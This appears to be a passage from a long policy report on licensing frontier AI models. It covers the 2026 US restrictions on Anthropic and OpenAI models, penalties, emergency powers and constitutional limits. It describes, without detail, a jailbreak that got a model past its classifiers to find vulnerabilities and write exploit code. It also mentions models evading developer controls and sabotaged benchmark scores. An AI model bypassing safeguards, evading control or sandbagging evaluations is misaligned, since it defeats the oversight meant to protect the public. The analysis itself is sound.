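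The effect of a backlog at the agency depends on what the law treats as the default. Under a permit system like RAAIA's, a developer that has heard nothing has no permission, so an understaffed agency would hold up developers even when their models are safe. The Romney bill requires a developer to test its model and notify the office, but it forbids release only after the Under Secretary has prohibited it, and it doesn't expressly make the developer wait for the review to finish. As written, the bill would let dangerous models through when the office was overworked, though officials might have closed that gap by regulation.

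Several changes would shorten the delay while keeping the power to refuse. An agency could approve a range of updates in advance, for example by letting a developer retrain a model freely as long as its scores on tests of dangerous capabilities stayed below a stated level. Judges could start reading the deployment application during training and leave only the final test results for the end. Sexton's staged release would let some customers use the model while the review continued. None of these changes would help much with a model that surprises its developer, but the licence is meant to delay such a model.

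### Which companies can afford the process

Opponents of licensing often argue that the largest companies would welcome it, since they can afford costs that would ruin a smaller rival. Suppose the tests, lawyers and paperwork for a set of permits cost $3 million. That is 21% of the $14.4 million that the company with 2,000 rented chips spends on training, but only 0.3% of a $1 billion training budget. Waiting for a permit is also harder on a company with one model than on a company that can sell last year's model in the meantime.

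CAIP answered part of this objection with RAAIA's fee exemptions, but government fees are likely to be a small part of the cost. RAAIA's scoring factors would also favor large companies, because an established laboratory has more resources, has a longer record of forecasts and is better known. RAIA's spending floor would exempt small developers from the process, and the FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors are only for the very largest developers.

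Even under those two bills, a large company could gain influence over the process. It would know more about frontier models than the officials writing the rules, employ many of the people an auditor might hire, and have the money to dispute every definition. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary can raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but cannot lower them, so if companies persuade one Under Secretary to exempt them, the next could not bring them back without a new law.

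## What happened when the US government held back models in 2026

Within two weeks in June 2026, the US government restricted new models from two companies, although no statute gave any agency the job of licensing them. It ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models, then asked OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its own. This is the closest the United States has come to licensing frontier models in practice.

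### From Mythos to the executive order

Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7 and kept it from the public because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Selected companies could use it through a programme called Project Glasswing to look for flaws in critical software. The announcement changed minds in the administration. Bullock (2026) recalls in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security.

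Officials drafted an executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days with a powerful model before its release. Politico published the draft on May 22. President Trump was due to sign it later that month but delayed signing after industry objections, including some from David Sacks, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some in the industry wanted 14 days. On June 2, Trump signed a version with a 30-day period.

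The signed order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework in the same 60 days. Under it, developers could ask whether a model qualified, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners, who would use it first. The order sets no limit on how long the partners-only stage may last.

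One clause says that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so officials can't use the section to require a licence. The clause doesn't forbid them to use other powers, and a later one preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used some of that authority.

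### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts.

The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Anthropic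 had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. *Just Security*'s "Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic 'Export Controls Directive'" identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. That law lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs an export licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent chip companies such letters about particular customers in China, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. It is also unclear whether a power concerned with weapons of mass destruction extends to a model that finds software flaws. Anthropic complied, and Commerce withdrew the order before a court could rule on it.

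Most of what is known about the evidence comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic was not a neutral party. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5.

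The government still had reason to worry, because if someone bypassed all of Fable's safeguards, anyone with an account could have the hacking ability that Anthropic had reserved for its Glasswing partners. Anthropic replied that nobody had found such a universal jailbreak, though it expected somebody eventually would. It also argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model.

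Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a first group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The controls ended on June 30, after 18 days, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day.

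As the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign staff to help the evaluators, and supply computing power for government tests. The June order had invited companies to offer early access voluntarily but had not mentioned staff or computing power. Bove adds that, according to Politico, Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

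### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

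OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI sent officials the names of proposed customers, and the officials responded, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). OpenAI said publicly that it was acting at the government's request and that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

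CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said on July 7 that OpenAI had approval. The company announced a public launch for July 9, which was 13 days after the preview began.

### How officials reached their decisions

No published test score triggered either restriction. When Commerce wrote to Anthropic, officials still had seven weeks to set the classified threshold that the June order called for. They judged GPT-5.6 by its resemblance to a rival's model, which amounts to an informal relative threshold. OpenAI concluded that Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, was below the company's own threshold. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. The government held the model back anyway, so a company can't assume that officials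 will agree with its own assessment.

A capability benchmark would have been little help with Fable, because everyone already knew the underlying model could hack. Officials needed to know how much the jailbreak gave an attacker, and no agreed measure of that existed. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

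- how far it takes the user beyond tools that are already widely available
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion, because Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit code. A regulator could easily check this by repeating the comparison. The other three criteria need more judgment, and Anthropic has not set a score at which a government should act.

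The Fable case also shows a limit of testing before release. In the weeks before launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards. If the law had required a licence, an agency might well have granted one on June 9. Amazon's findings would still have reached the government by June 12, and the agency would then have had to decide whether to suspend a model it had just approved. A licensing law therefore needs a standard for withdrawing a licence as well as for granting one.

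Both reviews took less time than the model bills would allow. RAAIA would give its judges 60 days, and the Romney bill allows 90 for a second review. The government could evidently decide in two or three weeks when senior officials were paying attention and the developer's engineers were on hand, but that is weak evidence of how quickly an agency could work with 30 models a year to examine. The government also saved some of this time by leaving out steps that a fair procedure would include, such as a written standard and a hearing.

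It is much harder to tell whether the restrictions made anyone safer. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, taking Fable offline prevented little or no harm, although officials may have had information they did not share. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 gave about 20 companies up to two weeks to find and fix flaws before attackers could use the model, but no one has shown that this prevented an attack. Both restrictions came within one month and concerned cyber capabilities, so they are not evidence of how officials would handle a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

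### Whether it amounted to licensing

A White House official responded to the report of a green light by telling Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the June order's clause on licensing and said any testing or meetings were voluntary. The administration has since favored another voluntary arrangement, a "morally binding" pact that relies largely on companies policing themselves, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

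This may be right about OpenAI's legal position, since nobody has identified a law that OpenAI would have broken by launching on time. But it does not describe what happened to Anthropic, which needed a licence to let any foreigner use Fable until Lutnick's letter ended that requirement. Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable, according to webindia123's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

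The Center for American Progress, a think tank that usually supports Democrats, makes the fullest case against the administration in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that by August the president was in effect deciding what standards a frontier model must meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it, all without explicit authority from Congress. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework early that month and declined to publish it. The Center argues that after what happened to Anthropic, any company would take a government request as a threat.

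The Center overstates the evidence from OpenAI by treating the green light as formal approval and leaving out the White House's denial. Axios's source also said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic cut off its customers' access to Fable and Mythos, so fear cannot fully explain OpenAI's cooperation. But OpenAI had planned an open launch, and its chief executive called the change "bad news". OpenAI would have found it very hard to refuse such a request just after seeing its main rival forced offline.

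The Center's larger concern is that a president could use this power to punish enemies or help friends. In one of its hypothetical cases, officials secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. In another, the president's family has invested in an AI company, and officials let that company release its model while delaying a competitor's.

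Anthropic had reason to fear retaliation. In February the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. On August 27 a federal court in California ruled that the label was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). That ruling concerned a different department's decision, so it doesn't show that Commerce was retaliating in June. Commerce had Amazon's report to act on, and the government also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no such feud. Outsiders can't determine whether Commerce was retaliating because the June letter is still secret.

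The Center accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a model, and says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to hold hearings and write a law that could include a clear, temporary power to restrict models. The law would require an administration to disclose any restriction, whatever authority it used, and would let the company go to court. It might also let Congress override the decision. The Center treats two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at such a law.

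Some of these safeguards would have helped more than others in June. Disclosure would have revealed the legal basis at once, although the government would have needed to withhold the jailbreak until Anthropic had fixed it. In court, Anthropic could have presented its evidence about Haiku 4.5, and the government would have had to answer it. A congressional override would have helped least, because Congress rarely passes anything in 18 days and the president could veto it. It would be more useful against a restriction that lasted for months.

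People who are usually wary of AI regulation have made similar complaints. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who argued for regulating companies instead of models, calls the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Roytburg and Nolan report that Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which wants more regulation, agrees about the problem, but ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for mandatory government standards, with a clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing a model that breaks them or poses a substantial risk to public safety.

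### Anthropic's draft bill

On June 10, two days before the government sent the letter holding back its models, Anthropic published a policy framework that called on Congress to require independent safety tests and let the government block or delay dangerous models. According to Quartz (2026), the framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. After the letter, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

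On October 16 Politico revealed a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, but press accounts of the two documents suggest that the bill is considerably narrower.

| | June framework | October draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| When the government could block a model | "significant risk of catastrophic harm" | a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
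| Sources of risk | biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, AI-accelerated AI development | biological weapons, cyberattacks, a model evading its developer's controls |

The first row combines the accounts in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The casualty and damage figures match those in California's SB 53. That law uses them to set what companies must assess and report, while Anthropic's draft would use them to limit what the government may stop.

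Under the draft bill, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each company and its models. Companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. Commerce would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the model. No other department or agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, TechSpot reports. The bill would also override some state AI laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

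Under these rules, Commerce would almost certainly have failed to stop Fable in June. It would have had to persuade a judge that a technique for finding minor flaws, which weaker models could also find, created an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The draft would do less about requests like the one OpenAI received because, as far as the published accounts show, officials could still make them. But a company could refuse more safely if it knew that only a judge could compel it.

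The draft angered many people who had regarded Anthropic as an ally. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model from being released. Hashim also fears that passing a weak law now would forestall a stronger one later.

The government can now act within hours through export controls, without having to show anyone its evidence. Anthropic's draft would replace that power with a court case, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model first and justify the order afterwards. A judge could still halt a model after release if the company kept the weights on its own servers, but some harm might already have happened.

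The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle than the casualty threshold. Suppose evaluators conclude that releasing a model creates a 5% chance that, within two years, someone will use it to start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 5,000 deaths, a hundred times the bill's threshold, but a judge could reasonably decide that the harm isn't imminent because it is neither likely nor close. The June framework's "significant risk" standard would cover this case much more easily. The list also no longer includes AI-accelerated AI development, the danger that Anthropic's chief executive emphasised in November when he called for a speed limit on it.

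Anthropic's argument is that the government had just used a broad power to hold back its best products for 18 days over a jailbreak the company considered trivial. A precise threshold and an independent judge would prevent a repeat under any president. But a law could require prompt review by a judge without requiring the danger to be imminent, so the objections to secret orders do not justify the imminence requirement, which is the narrowest part of the bill.

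Within four days of Politico's report, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The same disagreement has affected negotiations in the Senate. Punchbowl reported that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disputes with Anthropic put it on hold (summarised in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*). Anthropic wanted companies to be required to disclose their systems' risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to stop models by injunction.

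## Penalties, emergency powers and constitutional limits

Anthropic obeyed the government's June 2026 order instead of challenging it in court, and the penalties for disobeying were probably one reason. If the order rested on the Export Control Reform Act, as seems likely, anyone who wilfully violated it risked up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Among the licensing and compute bills, CAIP's 2024 bill (RAAIA) and the Sanders–Casar bill include prison terms, while the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and California's SB 27 rely on fines.

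| Bill | Offence | State of mind | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAAIA | training after a refusal, breaking permit conditions, lying in an application, ignoring an emergency order | knowing or openly defiant | 10 to 25 years in prison |
| RAAIA | using or improving a frontier model without a permit | none in Mowshowitz's account | 6 months to 1 year, plus fines |
| RAAIA | misleading application, sabotaged benchmark score | knowing or intentional | 6 months to 1 year, plus fines |
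| RAAIA | neglect of a requirement that leads to a failure | reckless | 6 months to 1 year, plus fines |
| Sanders–Casar | breaking the ban or the pause | intentional or reckless | up to 20 years; dissolution of the company |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | refusing to join the testing programme, or releasing a model without complying | none stated | at least $1 million a day, with no maximum |
| SB 27 | breaking the bill's requirements | civil penalties only | up to $1 million or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day |

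### Who could go to prison

RAAIA's longest sentences are for defiance and fraud. Mowshowitz thought such heavy penalties were probably fine, because prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant knowingly broke the rules or openly defied them. He conceded that an engineer who disregarded a permit condition might not deserve ten years, and hoped prosecutors would pursue the engineer's superiors instead. If they prosecuted the engineer anyway and won a conviction, a ten-year minimum would leave the judge little room to impose a shorter sentence.

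The Sanders–Casar bill has a lower maximum penalty but would apply to more people. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, people are generally reckless if they know of a substantial risk and go ahead anyway. The bill would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, beginning with the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

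When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, the leading laboratories and their investors would violate the ban as soon as it took effect. A prosecutor could use the announcement as evidence that everyone knew the risk.

Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. An inspector can identify enriched uranium with an instrument, but a jury in an AI case would have to decide whether some trait could lead to a kind of AI that nobody has built. The Constitution requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing clause about crimes that posed "a serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to estimate the risk of an imagined typical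 case. Defendants could challenge the phrase "could lead to" on the same grounds. Congress could reduce the problem by replacing the phrase with a list of specific abilities and a test for each.

For companies, the sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty", which Gizmodo explains as forcible shutdown and legal dissolution. Dissolving a company doesn't remove its model, since the weights would be among the most valuable assets a liquidator could sell. The sponsors would therefore have their new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The penalty may also be too severe to be a credible threat against a company whose models hospitals and government agencies use every day.

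### The incentive not to apply

Under RAAIA, a developer that never applies for a permit faces a lighter penalty than one that trains after a refusal. Suppose a company's executives mean to train a model whatever the agency decides, they expect a 40% chance of refusal, and investigators have an even chance of discovering an illegal run. If the executives never apply, their average sentence is at most

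0.5 × 1 year = 6 months.

If they apply, they commit no crime unless the agency refuses, but then they face at least ten years. Their average sentence is at least

0.4 × 0.5 × 10 years = 2 years.

Executives this determined would do better not to apply for a permit, and the agency would then never see their safety plan. Mowshowitz disliked this incentive and thought people who knowingly improve a frontier model without a permit should not receive light penalties, though he viewed merely using such a model differently. The incentive matters most for models that a company keeps for its own research, because a public launch would quickly reveal the missing permit.

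Congress could fix this by grading the offence according to what the developer knew. Someone who fine-tuned a model without realising it needed a permit could still face the lighter penalty. A company that forecast a score above the 80% threshold and trained the model anyway would face the felony charge.

The rules on honesty have the same problem. A knowingly false statement in an application is a felony, but a knowingly incomplete or misleading application is only a misdemeanor. A company with an alarming test result would therefore risk at least ten years in prison for altering it and at most one for leaving it out. Deliberately making a model score 79% would be a misdemeanor, while reporting a score of 85% as 79% would be a felony, even though both would mislead the agency equally. Jules Robins, who otherwise welcomed the bill, thought some of its punishments were light for violations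 that could prove pivotal.

### Daily fines and a large developer's revenue

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, sets a fine of "not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation". Biometric Update judged this high enough to hurt even the largest companies, but that depends on whether courts would impose fines well above the minimum.

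| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | $1 million as a share of daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | 73% |
| $5 billion | $13.7 million | 7.3% |
| $36.5 billion | $100 million | 1% |

The minimum fine could ruin the smallest company in the table but would have little effect on the largest. Suppose a new model would raise the largest company's revenue by 10%, or $10 million a day. If the company released the model 60 days before complying with the testing programme, it would gain $600 million in revenue and owe at least $60 million in fines. A court could impose a much larger fine, but the penalty clause gives no guidance on how much larger and doesn't specify whether the fine is civil or criminal.

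SB 27, by contrast, sets a maximum penalty but no minimum. The legislature has not yet chosen the percentage of global revenue. For the company with $36.5 billion in revenue, 0.1% would be $36.5 million a day, well above the $10 million it gains by breaking the rule. A penalty of 0.027% would barely cancel the gain, even if the state caught every violation. If the state caught one hidden violation in ten, the percentage would have to be about 0.27%. Detection will be hardest in the first 18 months, before independent verification begins.

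Lifland and colleagues worry that these civil penalties are too weak. Only the state attorney general could enforce them, and the bill has no criminal penalties. But the attorney general could also seek an injunction, a court order to stop the violation. Executives who ignored one could go to jail for contempt of court, which makes the bill stronger than it would be with fines alone.

Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for the developer of a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company in the example, 3% is about $1.1 billion, which would cancel the gain from a violation lasting up to 110 days. A revenue-based fine that accumulates daily deters long violations more strongly, but it can soon become absurd. At 1% a day, a single 100-day violation would cost a full year's revenue, and the company would surely invoke the Eighth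 Amendment's ban on excessive fines. The Supreme Court has not settled whether that ban protects corporations.

### Liability to victims

RAAIA would also give developers a duty of care to the public and let both victims and the government sue them. Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm even if it had been careful, with an exception for a "bona fide error", and courts could add punitive damages. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model was open source or that its misbehavior was unforeseeable.

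Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any responsible company. Suppose a model causes $3 billion of damage, and a court finds the company that deployed it 90% responsible and the developer 10%. If the deployer has only $200 million, the developer may have to pay the remaining $2.8 billion. Developers would have a strong reason to vet their business customers, but they might also refuse to deal with small ones.

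Mowshowitz supports strict liability for AI in principle but suspected that this version went too far, since CAIP had chosen nearly the harshest option on every point. The exception for honest error could soften the rule considerably. If a court excused every developer that had tested its model in good faith, the rule would be close to ordinary negligence.

### Emergency powers

Under RAAIA, the president could declare an emergency over an AI-related risk to national security. The government could then suspend permits, halt work on frontier AI, order safety precautions, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. It could also take any other action, consistent with the rest of the bill, that the agency's head considers necessary against an imminent major security risk. The emergency could last up to a year, and any extension would need approval from Congress.

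RAAIA's time limit on emergency powers is stricter than the usual one. Under the National Emergencies Act, a president can renew an emergency every year, and Congress can end it only by passing a resolution that the president may veto. RAAIA's powers would instead lapse unless Congress acted. But the limit would have little effect if a president could declare a new emergency over a slightly different risk as soon as the first one expired.

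A year is also a very long time for a company with a single product. The FRONTIER Act's suspensions last 45 or 90 days before the Secretary of Commerce has to renew them. Congress could set a similar initial time limit on RAAIA's powers without slowing the president's initial response.

The government has a better legal case for such measures if Congress has authorised them. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. RAAIA would supply that authority for model weights. The Fifth Amendment might still require the government to pay for what it took, and a frontier model could be worth billions of dollars. RAIA, the Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill, included compensation for innocent parties.

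Mowshowitz dislikes emergency powers and accepts that a government may invent an emergency to use them, but he could see no good alternative. He thought that if a president believed an AI system was about to cause a disaster, waiting for Congress to pass a law would be mad, and the president would probably act with or without a statute. Mowshowitz would rather have the power written into law, with elections as the democratic check on its use. The 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI support his prediction that a government would find some way to act. They give less support to his reliance on elections, because voters can't judge an order that the government keeps secret.

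### Whether a licence is a prior restraint on speech

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called RAAIA an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech in advance, and American courts rarely allow one. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order against a newspaper but suggested that the government could block publication of troopship sailing dates in wartime. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), it let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a restraint.

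Mowshowitz replied mainly that libertarian critics attack every bill in the same terms, so he can't judge from their alarm which bills are unconstitutional. He wanted critics who would give probabilities. This is a reasonable complaint about Duffield, who offered no argument in the statement, but it doesn't rebut Duffield's claim.

The constitutional limits on AI licensing depend heavily on whether a model counts as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held that encryption source code was speech and that requiring a licence to export it was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that decision when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit also treated code as speech but upheld a ban on posting a program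 that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

*Corley* is the more useful case for a licensing law. Programmers read source code to learn how something works, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights to find out what its developer thinks. A court that followed *Corley* would ask whether the law served an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and whether it restricted much more speech than necessary. Preventing mass casualties is plainly an important interest, but the government would have a harder time showing that a permit was necessary for the particular model.

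The answer may also differ among RAAIA's four permits. A hardware permit regulates chips, and a training permit regulates what a company does with them, so both should be fairly safe from constitutional challenge. A deployment permit is more vulnerable because the model produces text that people want to read. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a social media case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the related question of whether a choice made by an AI system still expresses the views of the people who own it, but the Court did not decide it.

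If courts treated a model as speech, RAAIA's licensing procedure would be very hard to defend. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed film licensing only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to justify any ban and bore the burden of proof. RAAIA's judges get 60 days and may miss the deadline, the applicant bears the burden of proof, and a rejected applicant has to sue. The agency can also mark down applicants for their reputation, a kind of discretion that courts distrust in speech licensing. Anthropic's draft bill comes much closer to meeting *Freedman*'s requirements, since the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it stopped a model.

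Extreme danger can still justify a restraint on publication. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge temporarily barred a magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other people published similar information. A licensing agency could likewise win in court and still fail to stop a model from spreading.

SB 27 raises different constitutional questions because it makes companies publish reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit sided with X against a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. Figures on compute are less controversial than opinions about hate speech, so California would have a better argument for SB 27. Companies might also object that a cap on all their compute regulates data centres in other states.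 The Supreme Court made that objection harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's rules on pork from out-of-state farms, but those rules applied only to meat sold in California.

### How much power Congress can delegate

RAAIA's agency would define the highest tier of concern, write the scoring rules and revise both. The Supreme Court allows this kind of delegation if Congress gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. It has only twice struck down a statute for giving the executive branch too much power, both times in 1935, and it applied the lenient test again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). An instruction to reduce major security risks from AI would probably satisfy that test.

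The prison sentences make the delegation question harder, because an agency that changes a threshold also changes who commits a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily ban new drugs, but left open whether delegations with criminal penalties need more specific guidance. That law required the attorney general to consider listed factors, such as the pattern of abuse and the risk to public health. RAAIA could take the same approach to defining an extremely high-concern system.

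In a separate clause, Congress would declare that it intends to delegate the power to reduce major AI risks by "any and all of the methods described in this Act", and that courts should interpret the law broadly. The clause is meant to provide the clear authorisation that the major questions doctrine requires.

The clause should work for the methods that RAAIA lists, such as permits and audits, but it is less helpful for methods the agency invents later. Mowshowitz thought the wording should make everyone uncomfortable, but he doubted that Congress could pass a new law each time the technology changed.

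### RAAIA's clauses on Congress and the courts

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called RAAIA the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read in his career. He objected most to six paragraphs that he thought would bypass any check from Congress or the courts. Mowshowitz reviewed those paragraphs and found some of Chilson's complaints justified.

Under the Congressional Review Act, major new rules normally wait 60 days so that Congress can consider them. RAAIA's agency could skip the wait if it found that delay would create a major security risk. Mowshowitz thought this reasonable, since Congress could still reject the rule afterwards. The president can already waive the wait in an emergency or for national security, so the main change is that an agency head could do it.

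Chilson's criticism of the next paragraph is better founded. If Congress rejects a rule, the agency normally can't issue another that is "substantially the same". Under RAAIA, a rule would count as different if it changed one material threshold or consequence by at least 20%. If Congress rejected a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the agency could then issue one of 8 × 10²⁴, which is stricter. That 20% change is smaller than the 30% error that the European Commission tolerates in a developer's estimate of its compute. Mowshowitz called the provision "shenanigans" and wanted CAIP to delete it. He wanted agencies instead to label any rule that resembled a rejected one, so that Congress could quickly reject it again or change its mind.

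Chilson also quoted the bill's limit on judicial review of tightened definitions and scoring rules. Mowshowitz first expected a judge to laugh at it, but then decided its two exceptions were fairly reasonable. One applies if a company can prove that setting a rule aside poses no major risk. That would be hard to prove, so most challenges would rely on the other exception, that the agency exceeded its authority. A court would almost certainly hear constitutional claims under that exception, because an agency has no authority to violate the Constitution. Companies would mainly lose the ordinary argument that a rule was arbitrary or poorly reasoned, which is a serious loss when the rule decides whether they can train a model.

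Under the bill's severability clause, if a court found part of the law unconstitutional, the rest would survive unless keeping it would make major risks worse. Matt Mittelsteadt attacked the clause, accusing CAIP of almost literally writing that AI is too scary to follow the Constitution. Mowshowitz also disliked it at first but came to accept it. He noticed that it protects the rest of the law less than the usual severability clause, which preserves whatever remains.

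Under the last sentence of the clause, courts would amend an invalid provision so that it reduces risk as far as the Constitution permits. Mowshowitz liked this idea, if it is legal, but it probably isn't in the form CAIP wrote. Courts will sometimes choose a reading that saves a statute, as the Supreme Court did in 2012 when it upheld the penalty for lacking health insurance as a tax. But in *Ayotte v. Planned Parenthood* (2006) the Court warned against rewriting a law to make it constitutional, because writing laws is the legislature's job. A developer facing criminal penalties could also object that it had no notice of a rule a judge had only just written. CAIP could have got most of the benefit by drafting a weaker fallback version of each vulnerable provision for Congress to enact in advance.

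### Powers the government already has

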